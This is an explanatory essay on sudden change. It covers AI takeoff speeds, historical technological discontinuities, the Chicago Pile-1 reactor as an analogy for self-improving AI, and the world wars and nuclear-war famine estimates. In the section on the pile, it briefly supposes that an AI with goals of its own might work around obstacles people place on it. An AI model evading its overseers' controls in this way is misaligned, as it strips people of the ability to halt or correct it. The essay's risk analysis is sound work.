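# Superintelligence, nanotechnology and war as sources of sudden change

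## What makes a change abrupt, and what makes it out of control

Superintelligence, self-replicating nanotechnology and large-scale war are three possible sources of sudden change, meaning change that remakes the world faster than people can respond to it. War has a long record, but the other two do not exist yet. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Self-replicating nanotechnology would be molecular-scale machinery that builds products, including copies of itself, by placing reactive molecules precisely.

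The idea that technology might cause some kind of break in history is at least seventy years old. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil discusses this remark in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The term caught on, but according to the introductory site AISafety.info, it has since taken on so many meanings that AI alignment researchers now rarely use it.

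"Sudden" and "out of control" are vague unless defined. Two people can agree on every fact in a forecast and still disagree about whether it describes a sudden change, because they mean different things by "sudden."

### Superintelligence and takeoff

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, which are a machine that thinks as people do but faster, a collective of smaller minds that work well together, and a mind that can do intellectual tasks humans cannot manage in practice at any speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the book's chapter on these forms, adds that a collective improves when it gains members or organizes them better. Such a superintelligence could grow one member at a time and might have no particular arrival date.

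Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Later writers have mostly used shorter timescales. Below, "fast" means months or less and "slow" means years or more.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative, because doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, several times the world economy's current growth rate. The research group AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio to the past, looking for times when output doubled over some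 period without having already doubled over a period four times as long. It found one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but the Industrial Revolution did not qualify as sudden by this standard.

### Jumps, races and surprises

Sometimes "sudden" means a jump above trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the earlier trend predicted, and measures it by how many years of progress at the old rate arrive at once. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. That rise of 200 would have taken a century at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate, and one of a hundred or more large.

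The results do not always match a technology's reputation. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. Penicillin did not cause a jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts checked, 12 had at least one large jump clearly distinct from the earlier trend. Because the group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, that share of about a third is more of an upper bound than an estimate for technology in general.

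A change can seem sudden to the people living through it without counting as a discontinuity under the method that AI Impacts (2019) describes, which measures progress against the past trend. If a century passes without progress and then a century's worth arrives in a week, this would not count as a discontinuity, because progress has only returned to the trend line.

A process can also be sudden without any jump, because it outruns people's ability to respond. The National Research Council's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002) gives two definitions. In the technical definition, something pushes the climate across a threshold, and the climate then moves to a new state at a pace that is set by the climate itself and is faster than the cause. In the definition for public debate, a change is abrupt if it comes so quickly and unexpectedly that people or ecosystems have difficulty adapting. About 11,500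 years ago, at the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold interval, central Greenland did most of its warming in about ten years. That is very short on a geological timescale, but it is long enough for a town to build a sea wall, though probably not for a forest to adapt much.

Whether a change is too fast to control depends on how quickly it happens and how quickly people can respond. Laws, treaties and safety tests take months or years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI will force the world to make decisions much faster than its institutions normally can. That could happen even if progress is smooth. AISafety.info says that takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a debate that has shifted from whether progress will be fast to whether it will be continuous.

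Whether a change comes as a surprise depends on who was looking and how often. Kurzweil tells a parable about a man who stays home to keep lily pads, which double every few days, from covering his lake. When they cover less than one percent of the water, he decides it is safe to take a vacation. He returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

Suppose a pond has room for about 16.8 million lily pads. It starts with one, and the number doubles every month. The owner visits once a year. On the first visit there is one pad. On the second there are 4,096, which cover 0.02 percent of the surface, so the pond looks clean. On the third visit the pads cover the whole pond. A neighbor who checked every month during the second year would have seen coverage double at a constant rate, from 0.05 percent to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3, 6, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100.

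The third visit would show about 4,096 years of progress in one year if the owner had drawn a straight line through the first two, an enormous discontinuity by AI Impacts' arithmetic, but it would fall exactly on trend if the owner had expected steady doubling. An exponential curve has no point at which growth becomes noticeable, although Kurzweil writes of one and calls it the "knee of the curve". The apparent bend moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. Kurzweil partly concedes this later in the chapter, where he says that there is no mathematical rupture and that the break appears only from our present, limited point of view.

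Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Yet AI Impacts looked at the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings cover programs for ordinary computers and leave out the special machine that beat Kasparov, so the comparison is loose. Still, anyone who had followed them would have expected strong machines.

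Even frequent measurements can also miss a coming change if they track the wrong quantity. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which the part that AI drives is small but grows much faster than the rest. Total output barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything, and then it rises sharply. Engineers who had tracked the technology would describe years of gradual progress, while economists who had tracked output would describe a shock. The change might well count as abrupt by Christiano's test.

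### Feedback loops and the shape of growth

The lily pads spread as they did because each new pad makes more pads. A process like this, whose output becomes part of its input, is a feedback loop. Its generation time is how long the loop takes to go round once, and its doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If each round adds 10 percent, the quantity doubles after a little over seven rounds, which is about seven years if the generation time is one year and about a week if it is one day. Knowing that a loop exists is therefore seldom enough; we also need to know how much each round adds and how long a round takes.

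Growth without a feedback loop is usually linear, meaning that the quantity rises by the same amount each year regardless of its size. In exponential growth, the quantity rises by the same percentage each year, so its doubling time stays fixed. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity does, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows three quantities that all start at 100 and reach 200 in year 20.

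| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 150 | 141 | 133 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 35 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 39 | 295 | 386 | 4,000 |
| 40 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |

For the first twenty years the three quantities are hard to tell apart, particularly if the measurements are rough, and in year 10 the hyperbolic one is the smallest. After year 20 it doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on. Its formula is 4,000 divided by the years left before year 40, so in year 40 it has no value. No real quantity can become infinite, so one that has followed a hyperbolic curve must depart from it before the date when the curve becomes infinite.

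Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the curve used to extrapolate earlier progress. AI Impacts measured the tonnage of the British navy's largest class of warship against several trends. Between 1637 and 1876 it counts eleven discontinuities of more than ten years against a linear or exponential trend, and none against a hyperbolic one. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in ship size and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend.

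The best-known hyperbola in this literature reached its predicted end date three weeks ago. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) describes how the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and published it in 1960. They reasoned roughly that more people cooperate and invent more, live better as a result, and so multiply further. Their formula is about 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, when population would become infinite. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and the real margin of error was five and a half years either way.

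The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. For 2020 it gives about 26 billion people, but there were fewer than 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen thinks von Foerster left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. The growth rate has to keep climbing on a hyperbola, but it peaked in 1963 at just over 2 percent a year, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), and by 2020 it was below 1 percent. So the loop began to weaken about thirty years before this was clear from the total. The growth rate therefore gives earlier warning than the total, whether of an explosion or of its end.

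### Three tests of control

A change can be sudden without being out of control. The telegraph cable of 1858 was one of the largest jumps on AI Impacts' list, but its operators could have halted the service by stopping work. "Out of control" can mean that a process continues without further human decisions, that nobody can stop it, or that nobody can undo its effects. A process may meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

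Whether a process continues without further human decisions is usually a matter of degree. Bostrom calls the turning point in AI "crossover", beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* applies the idea to a hypothetical case in which Google makes web searches 10 percent faster. Google's staff spend perhaps half a percent of their working hours searching the web, so they save 0.05 percent of their time and make the next improvement faster by a factor of 1.0005. This is a feedback loop, but people still do nearly all the work, and the loop would end if they stopped. A company whose product did most of the work of improving itself would be past crossover.

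Whether anyone can stop a process depends on who they are and what means and time they have. Population growth continued only because couples kept deciding to have children, but no single person or government could have halted it worldwide. It slowed because many couples separately changed their minds. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor keeps itself going, but the operators can shut it down. An avalanche needs no further decisions and has no operators, which is why Vinge (2005), a novelist and mathematician, used an avalanche as a comparison for a takeoff that might last under a hundred hours.

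Speed matters because stopping a change takes time, and the longer it takes, the earlier someone has to act and the weaker the evidence they have. If the pond's owner needs three months to bring in equipment and clear the pads, the work has to begin by the time the pads cover 12.5 percent of the pond. If the job takes six months, it has to begin by 1.6 percent, and if it takes a year, by 0.02 percent, when the pond still looks clean.

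Stopping the cause of a change may not undo its effects. The National Research Council explains this with a ball on a curved track that rests on a pivot, like a seesaw with a cup at each end. If someone presses lightly on the far arm and lets go, the ball rocks and settles back in its own cup. If they press harder, it rolls over the middle into the other cup and stays there after they let go. Physicists call this lasting result of a temporary push hysteresis. Similarly, Kurzweil's lake owner could clear away the lily pads when he got home, but that would not bring back the fish.

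### Questions for every case

The cases differ too much to measure on a single scale. Some are history, some are under way in 2026, and some are forecasts about machines nobody has built. But the same seven questions apply to all of them.

- How fast does it move? The doubling time or generation time is the best answer where there is one, along with the size of any jump above trend.
- What warning is there, and who would be in a position to notice it?
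- What drives it? The driver may be a feedback loop, a single discovery, or people reacting to one another.
- What limits it? Every loop runs short of something in the end, and the shortage may come early or late.
- Who can steer it, and can they act in less time than the process needs to get away from them?
- Can anyone reverse its effects once it has stopped?
- How good is the evidence? A record of something that happened deserves more weight than a measurement of something half finished, which in turn deserves more than a model's forecast or an argument that nobody has been able to test.

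## The atomic bomb, 1938 to 1945

Scientists went from an unexplained laboratory result to a working atomic bomb in less than seven years. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times, according to Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), an essay for AI Impacts.

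Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT. AI Impacts extended that trend in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* and found that the first atomic bombs were a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress. Other ways of drawing the trend still give more than three thousand.

The atomic bomb brought a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but it may not have brought one in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 prices, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime project over the nine bombs that existed by the end of 1946 raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the cost of a conventional bomb's other parts.

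### From fission to the Trinity test

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. This was strange, because a barium atom weighs little more than half as much as a uranium atom. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and that some of its mass had turned into energy.

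Niels Bohr brought news of nuclear fission to Princeton on January 16, 1939, and four American laboratories soon confirmed it. By April two teams at Columbia University had published evidence that a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which might split further nuclei. At about this time, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and a few colleagues agreed to stop publishing for fear of helping the Nazis, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). Government secrecy followed, so outsiders could no longer track the work as it became important.

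Szilard also drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) describes. Fermi's group built test piles of uranium and graphite, first in New York and then in Chicago, and on December 2, 1942, one of them sustained a chain reaction. The government was in a hurry, and before anyone had shown that this would work, it was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over a $350 million plant based on the same principle. The whole project cost about $2 billion at the time. Its first test explosion, Trinity, took place on July 16, 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

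### Who saw it coming

Fermi had split uranium in his laboratory in Rome in 1934 without realizing it. He thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium, and he won the 1938 Nobel Prize for that work. Nobody noticed the mistake for almost five years. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, most physicists did not think an atomic bomb was possible even a few years before it existed.

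Some experts still doubted that the bomb would work when it was nearly ready. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces, predicted, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and knew the navy's weapons well. To anyone who has not studied nuclear physics, it sounds absurd that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city when pushed together very quickly.

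Leahy was an expert in chemical explosives, and a thousand years of experience with them supported his view, but the atomic bomb did not belong to that trend. Physicists could have told him so, and they based their confidence on a calculation about neutrons.

### Below the threshold

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, and atoms absorb others without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A bigger pile has a higher k, because a neutron has more chances to hit uranium before it escapes.

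Suppose 1,000 neutrons enter a pile in which k is 0.9. They lead to 900 more, then 810, then 729, and the chain dies out after producing 10,000 neutrons in all, counting the first thousand. The total is the starting number divided by 1 − k, so it is 100,000 if k is 0.99 and a million if k is 0.999. Uranium constantly gives off a few neutrons by itself, so a pile with k below 1 settles at a steady level of activity. At k = 1 the formula has no finite answer, and above 1 activity keeps growing until something changes k.

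Fermi's team measured the activity every night as they added layers of graphite and uranium. The table shows some results from Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), a wartime report that the government later declassified. The last column is the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the activity.

| Layers | Activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
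|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | |

The last column is far easier to extrapolate than the activity, since it falls fairly steadily and reaches zero at about layer 56, where k is 1. Fermi could therefore predict the critical layer before the team built it. He knew from theory which quantity to plot, but theory alone would not have been enough for the prediction. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required.

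### The slow rise in Chicago

The pile stood in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. Rods coated in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held k below 1. On December 2 the physicist George Weil pulled the last rod out a little at a time. After each pull the activity climbed and leveled off, as Fermi had said it would. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another foot, and the activity kept climbing without leveling off, as he had told a colleague it would.

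The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes the precautions. An automatic rod would drop in if the activity rose too high. Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut a rope and release another rod, and three men waited above the pile, ready to pour a cadmium solution over it. None of these measures proved necessary. The pile reached a power of about half a watt. By the official account, Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, but Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says it was critical for only four and a half minutes.

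With the rods out, k was 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was only 0.06 percent larger than the one before, and the number took about 1,155 generations to double. The doubling time also depended on the length of a generation, and an unusual property of uranium helped Fermi by making the average generation longer.

More than 99 percent of the neutrons from a fission are "prompt", appearing within a trillionth of a second. The remaining 0.6 percent or so come later, from unstable fragments of the split nucleus. These delayed neutrons take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to appear, and about 13 seconds on average. They are few, but late enough to stretch the average generation to roughly 0.08 seconds. Multiplying this by 1,155 gives a doubling time of about a minute and a half. Fermi's report gives about one minute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*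 (2013) gives two.

Without the delay, the same k would have been deadly. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, calculates that a pile with a k of 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone would have doubled its activity every tenth of a second, growing a millionfold in two seconds. In the real pile, prompt neutrons alone gave a k of only 0.9946, so the reaction could not sustain itself without the delayed neutrons.

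That delay made the pile easy to run. Fermi found that with a control rod one centimeter beyond the critical position, the activity took hours to build up. An operator could hold it steady by hand, occasionally moving the rod a centimeter or two to offset changes in air pressure. But the safe range was narrow, because with k about 0.65 percent above 1, the prompt neutrons could have sustained the reaction alone.

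### Eighty doublings

A weapon has to cross that threshold as fast as possible. Conventional explosives squeeze the metal until the prompt neutrons alone give a k of perhaps 2.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose k is 2 and a generation lasts ten billionths of a second. The number of fissions then doubles with every generation.

After 80 doublings, or 0.8 millionths of a second, one neutron has led to about 2.4 trillion trillion fissions. That is enough to split nearly every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most readily. The fissions release as much energy as about 18,000 tons of TNT. In *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (2023), Sulgiye Park puts the Hiroshima bomb at around 15,000 tons and the Nagasaki bomb at 21,000.

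As with the lily pads, almost all the growth comes at the end. After 70 of the 80 doublings, the bomb has released the energy of about 18 tons of TNT, a thousandth of the total. The rest comes in the last tenth of a microsecond. Then the metal flies apart, neutrons escape, and k drops below 1. People can decide whether to set off a bomb, but nobody can control the reaction once it has begun. The same kind of chain reaction grew slowly enough in Fermi's reactor for him to do calculations on a slide rule while it ran.

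### What the pile has to do with AI

In his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky used the Chicago pile to think about AI that improves AI. He observed that adding layer 57, which was much like layer 56, raised k from just below 1 to just above it. Someone who had assumed that one more layer would make little difference could have caused a disaster. For an AI, k would be roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, so progress would die out if k were below 1 and compound if it were above 1.

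The distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons also applies to AI. If an AI has to wait for a new chip factory before it can improve again, the wait acts like a delayed neutron. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" when it can reinvest its gains quickly, for example because rewriting its own software would help it just as much as the new factory. On this picture, people would have time to react as long as the AI's self-improvement depends on slow steps.

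Yudkowsky says that he does not intend an argument by analogy, and that uranium is only a simple case to start with. One reader of the 2008 post complained that the story established nothing that the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in that debate, would have denied. That seems right. The pile shows that a steady increase in an input can produce an abrupt change in behavior, but not whether k for AI research is above 1.

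Yudkowsky himself also names several differences. Neutrons repeat the same step, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so k might fall as the easy improvements run out. An AI with goals of its own might also try to get around an obstacle, whereas a pile does not push the control rod back out.

The most worrying difference is in what people understand. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that knowledge kept Chicago safe far more than safety equipment did, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood his pile. That's fair, but it gives too little credit to the nightly measurements, which corrected the team's first estimates. Good theory can also miss things, as it did in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test that the supplement itself mentions.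 The explosion was three times as large as the bomb's designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. An AI developer without Fermi's theory could still copy his caution by measuring how much each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, and by moving in small steps.

### Why the bomb itself was a jump

Grace thinks it is a mistake to infer that AI will probably make a huge leap because nuclear weapons did and AI might also have a critical mass. When a pile goes critical, one object changes over minutes or less, whereas the leap from TNT to the bomb changed what a whole technology could do and had a different cause.

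Nuclear weapons run on chain reactions, as chemical explosives do, but they use a different source of energy. Grace's *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules and uranium about 80 million, roughly 17 million times as much, with a wide empty gap between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one. Even a poor nuclear weapon was therefore going to be a large jump in explosive power. The first bombs delivered only about 0.03 percent of uranium's potential energy for their weight, yet they still released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

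Critical mass explains little of the leap. Nobody knew that it was important to concentrate the right kind of uranium until after the discovery of fission, and if weapons had improved smoothly from then until 1945, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year. Grace suggested that critical mass ruled out feeble early versions, since a bomb either sustains a chain reaction or does little. One reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with the force of about ten tons of TNT. Another replied that it was still powerful for its weight.

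Grace sees nothing in AI that obviously corresponds to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. There is no known source of intelligence millions of times richer than the current one, with nothing in between. This removes one reason to expect a leap, but it is a weaker reason to rule one out, because in 1937 nobody knew of a practical way to cross the gap in energy either.

### How often technologies jump

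A single famous case is a poor guide to what usually happens, which is why AI Impacts went looking for others. Counting doubtful cases, 20 of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' survey had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. Just ten events produced all the large, clear jumps in the 12 trends mentioned earlier:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
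- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

Several of these jumps came from steady progress that the records didn't show. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) explains how this happened with flight. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919 a plane with enough range crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Years of gains in speed entered the record at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. People could have predicted that jump from the speed and range of rockets, but not from the Atlantic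 record alone.

Jumps were also more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well the product did its job. Trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, counting small and doubtful ones, and the other trends had 0.7. Some of the record holders weren't very useful. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. People may search harder for improvements in the things they care about most, and so find more of the small steps that keep progress smooth. The bomb fits this idea, because its power per weight leapt with no clear gain in cost.

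On average, a trend in the survey had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, clear jump, a rate that is low partly because many of the trends cover centuries in which little happened. About 14 percent of all progress came in such jumps. This second figure is the better starting point for a fast-moving technology such as AI, though it too is more of an upper bound. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years, but two trends are a small sample.

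So a large jump in any particular measure of AI is unlikely, though such jumps have happened in other technologies. A fast takeoff is closer to a sharp change in the rate of progress, since the Chicago pile's activity began to grow in a new way when it went critical, rather than jumping to a high level. Sharp changes in rate were more common than large jumps. Grace found at least one in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward, as happened with superconductors. Their record temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

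## War: the world wars and a nuclear exchange

The Second World War wrecked much of the industrial world in six years, and most of the damaged countries then recovered within about a decade. A nuclear war could do more damage in a few hours, and earlier wars are a much weaker guide to what would follow.

### What the world wars cost

The First World War killed some 15 to 20 million people, and the Second killed some 60 to 80 million, about 3 percent of the world's population. The population was growing by roughly 1 percent a year, so the deaths in the Second World War equaled about three years of growth and are barely visible on a long-run chart of world population.

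The losses were far heavier where the armies fought. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, around one in seven. Belarus lost perhaps a quarter of its population and did not regain its prewar size until about 1970.

Output fell further than population in many countries but recovered sooner. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's output halved between 1940 and 1945 and passed its 1940 level in about 1953. France also lost about half its output and recovered by about 1949. Survivors who know how to run a factory can rebuild one in a year or two, but it takes a generation to replace the dead. The American economy grew throughout the war, so a rich country was also left to send help.

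### Sixty-six bombed cities

Japan provides the best test of how places recover from sudden destruction. American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people, mostly in the last five months of the war. On the night of March 9, 1945, more than 300 planes dropped napalm on Tokyo for three hours. The fires burned 16 square miles and killed at least 80,000 people, about as many as one atomic bomb dropped by a single plane killed at Hiroshima five months later.

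In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, the economists Davis and Weinstein (2002) used this destruction to test whether a large but temporary shock permanently changes a city's size relative to others in its country, as a hard push does to the position of the ball on the curved track. If city growth is a series of random steps, a bombed city should stay behind. If people gather in a place because of its harbor or river plain, they should come back, because those features are still there after the bombing.

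The data cover 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. Bombing left about 80 percent of them almost untouched, including Kyoto, which the Americans spared for its history, and Sapporo, which was mostly out of range. Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth afterward. Other things besides bombing affected wartime growth, so they used only the part of that growth they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

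Davis and Weinstein summarize the recovery in a single coefficient, which would be zero if cities recovered none of what they lost and −1 if they recovered all of it. The estimate for 1960 was −1.05. When they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, it was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965. So a city that the bombing left 20 percent smaller, relative to the others, had regained about 15 of those 20 points by 1960 and all of them by 1965. Government money explains little of this. In the four most heavily damaged cities, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth, out of totals between 55 and 96 percent.

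Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most cities. The first atomic bomb killed about 21 percent of Hiroshima's people at once and the second killed 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's, and many Japanese were afraid of radiation. By comparison, bombing killed about 1 percent of residents on average across the 144 cities with any casualties. Most of the people who left these cities had fled and could go home, which makes the cities' recovery less surprising.

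Davis and Weinstein (2004) looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities in a second study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*. A typical city regained its share of manufacturing and even the particular industries it had before. Individual streets recovered less completely. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, an article on the Tokyo firebombing, reports modest social and economic inequalities within the city that lasted for decades.

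These studies compare each city with other Japanese cities, so they would show a full recovery even if all of Japan had stayed poor. They also describe a country where most cities were intact, farms still worked, and food aid was arriving from abroad. They are good evidence that people return to ruined places when the rest of the country can support them.

### Half an hour to decide

At the start of 2026, nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They had deployed about 4,012 of these with operational forces and kept 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The total has fallen from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s and is still falling, but the number available for use has started to rise. The chapter puts it at 9,745, about 130 more than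 a year earlier. The United States and Russia each have around 1,770 deployed warheads, according to estimates cited in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine off the coast may take ten or fifteen minutes. Satellites must first detect the launch and officers must report it, so a president might have ten minutes or less to choose a response. An attack could destroy missiles in their silos, which gives a leader a reason to launch them before it lands. A large exchange could be over in a few hours.

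A nuclear exchange could start without anyone wanting it, because each side's preparations give the other a reason to prepare faster. Each round of this escalation took a day or more in the summer of 1914, but could take half an hour with missiles. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, Russia mobilized, Germany responded, and by August 4 five great powers were at war. Historians still argue about how far Germany wanted that war, but few of the governments involved would have chosen the one they got.

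The loop could also start with a mistake. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. The Soviet Union's new warning satellites had reported a missile launch from the United States, and they soon reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to advise his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing, although it could not yet have detected missiles beyond the horizon. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about fifty-fifty.

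Petrov was right that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation, so the danger of war that night can easily be overstated. But those extra checks depended on people having time and being willing to make them.

A false alarm is most likely to start a war during a crisis, when a real attack is more plausible. Suppose satellites raise a false alarm once every thousand nights, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is one in a million. An alarm is then about a thousand times more likely to be false than real, and the officer on duty should disbelieve it. In a severe crisis the chance of an attack might rise to one in a thousand, and the same alarm would be as likely to be real as false. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came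 at a tense time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

### Soot and famine

In a nuclear war, hunger might kill more people than the explosions. Soot in the lower atmosphere soon settles or washes out in the rain, but according to the theory of nuclear winter, intense fires in burning cities could lift it into the stratosphere, above the weather. There it would block sunlight for years. The land would cool and harvests would fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

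In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how severe the famine would be by modeling the effects of different amounts of soot on the climate, crops and fisheries. The table shows three of their cases. They assumed that countries stop trading food and that the remaining food goes to as many people as it can keep alive.

| War | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tons) | Killed directly (millions) | Starved by end of year two (millions) |
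|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

In each case famine kills at least nine times as many people as the weapons do. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes of extinction, compares these results with those of Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which predicts much less soot and milder effects.

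Reisner's group simulated a 15-kiloton explosion over a suburb of Atlanta and scaled the result up to a hundred explosions to match the smaller war between India and Pakistan. Of roughly 3.7 million tons of soot, only about 0.2 million rose high enough to linger, a twenty-fifth of what Xia's group assumed. Critics, some of whom later worked on Xia's study, replied that the suburb had too little fuel for a firestorm and that the simulation covered only the first 40 minutes of the fire. Both criticisms seem fair, but it is also reasonable to doubt that a modern concrete city would burn as Hiroshima did.

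The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did not estimate their consequences. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people would react, and it called for systematic comparisons between models. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an article on the review, describes scientists as divided.

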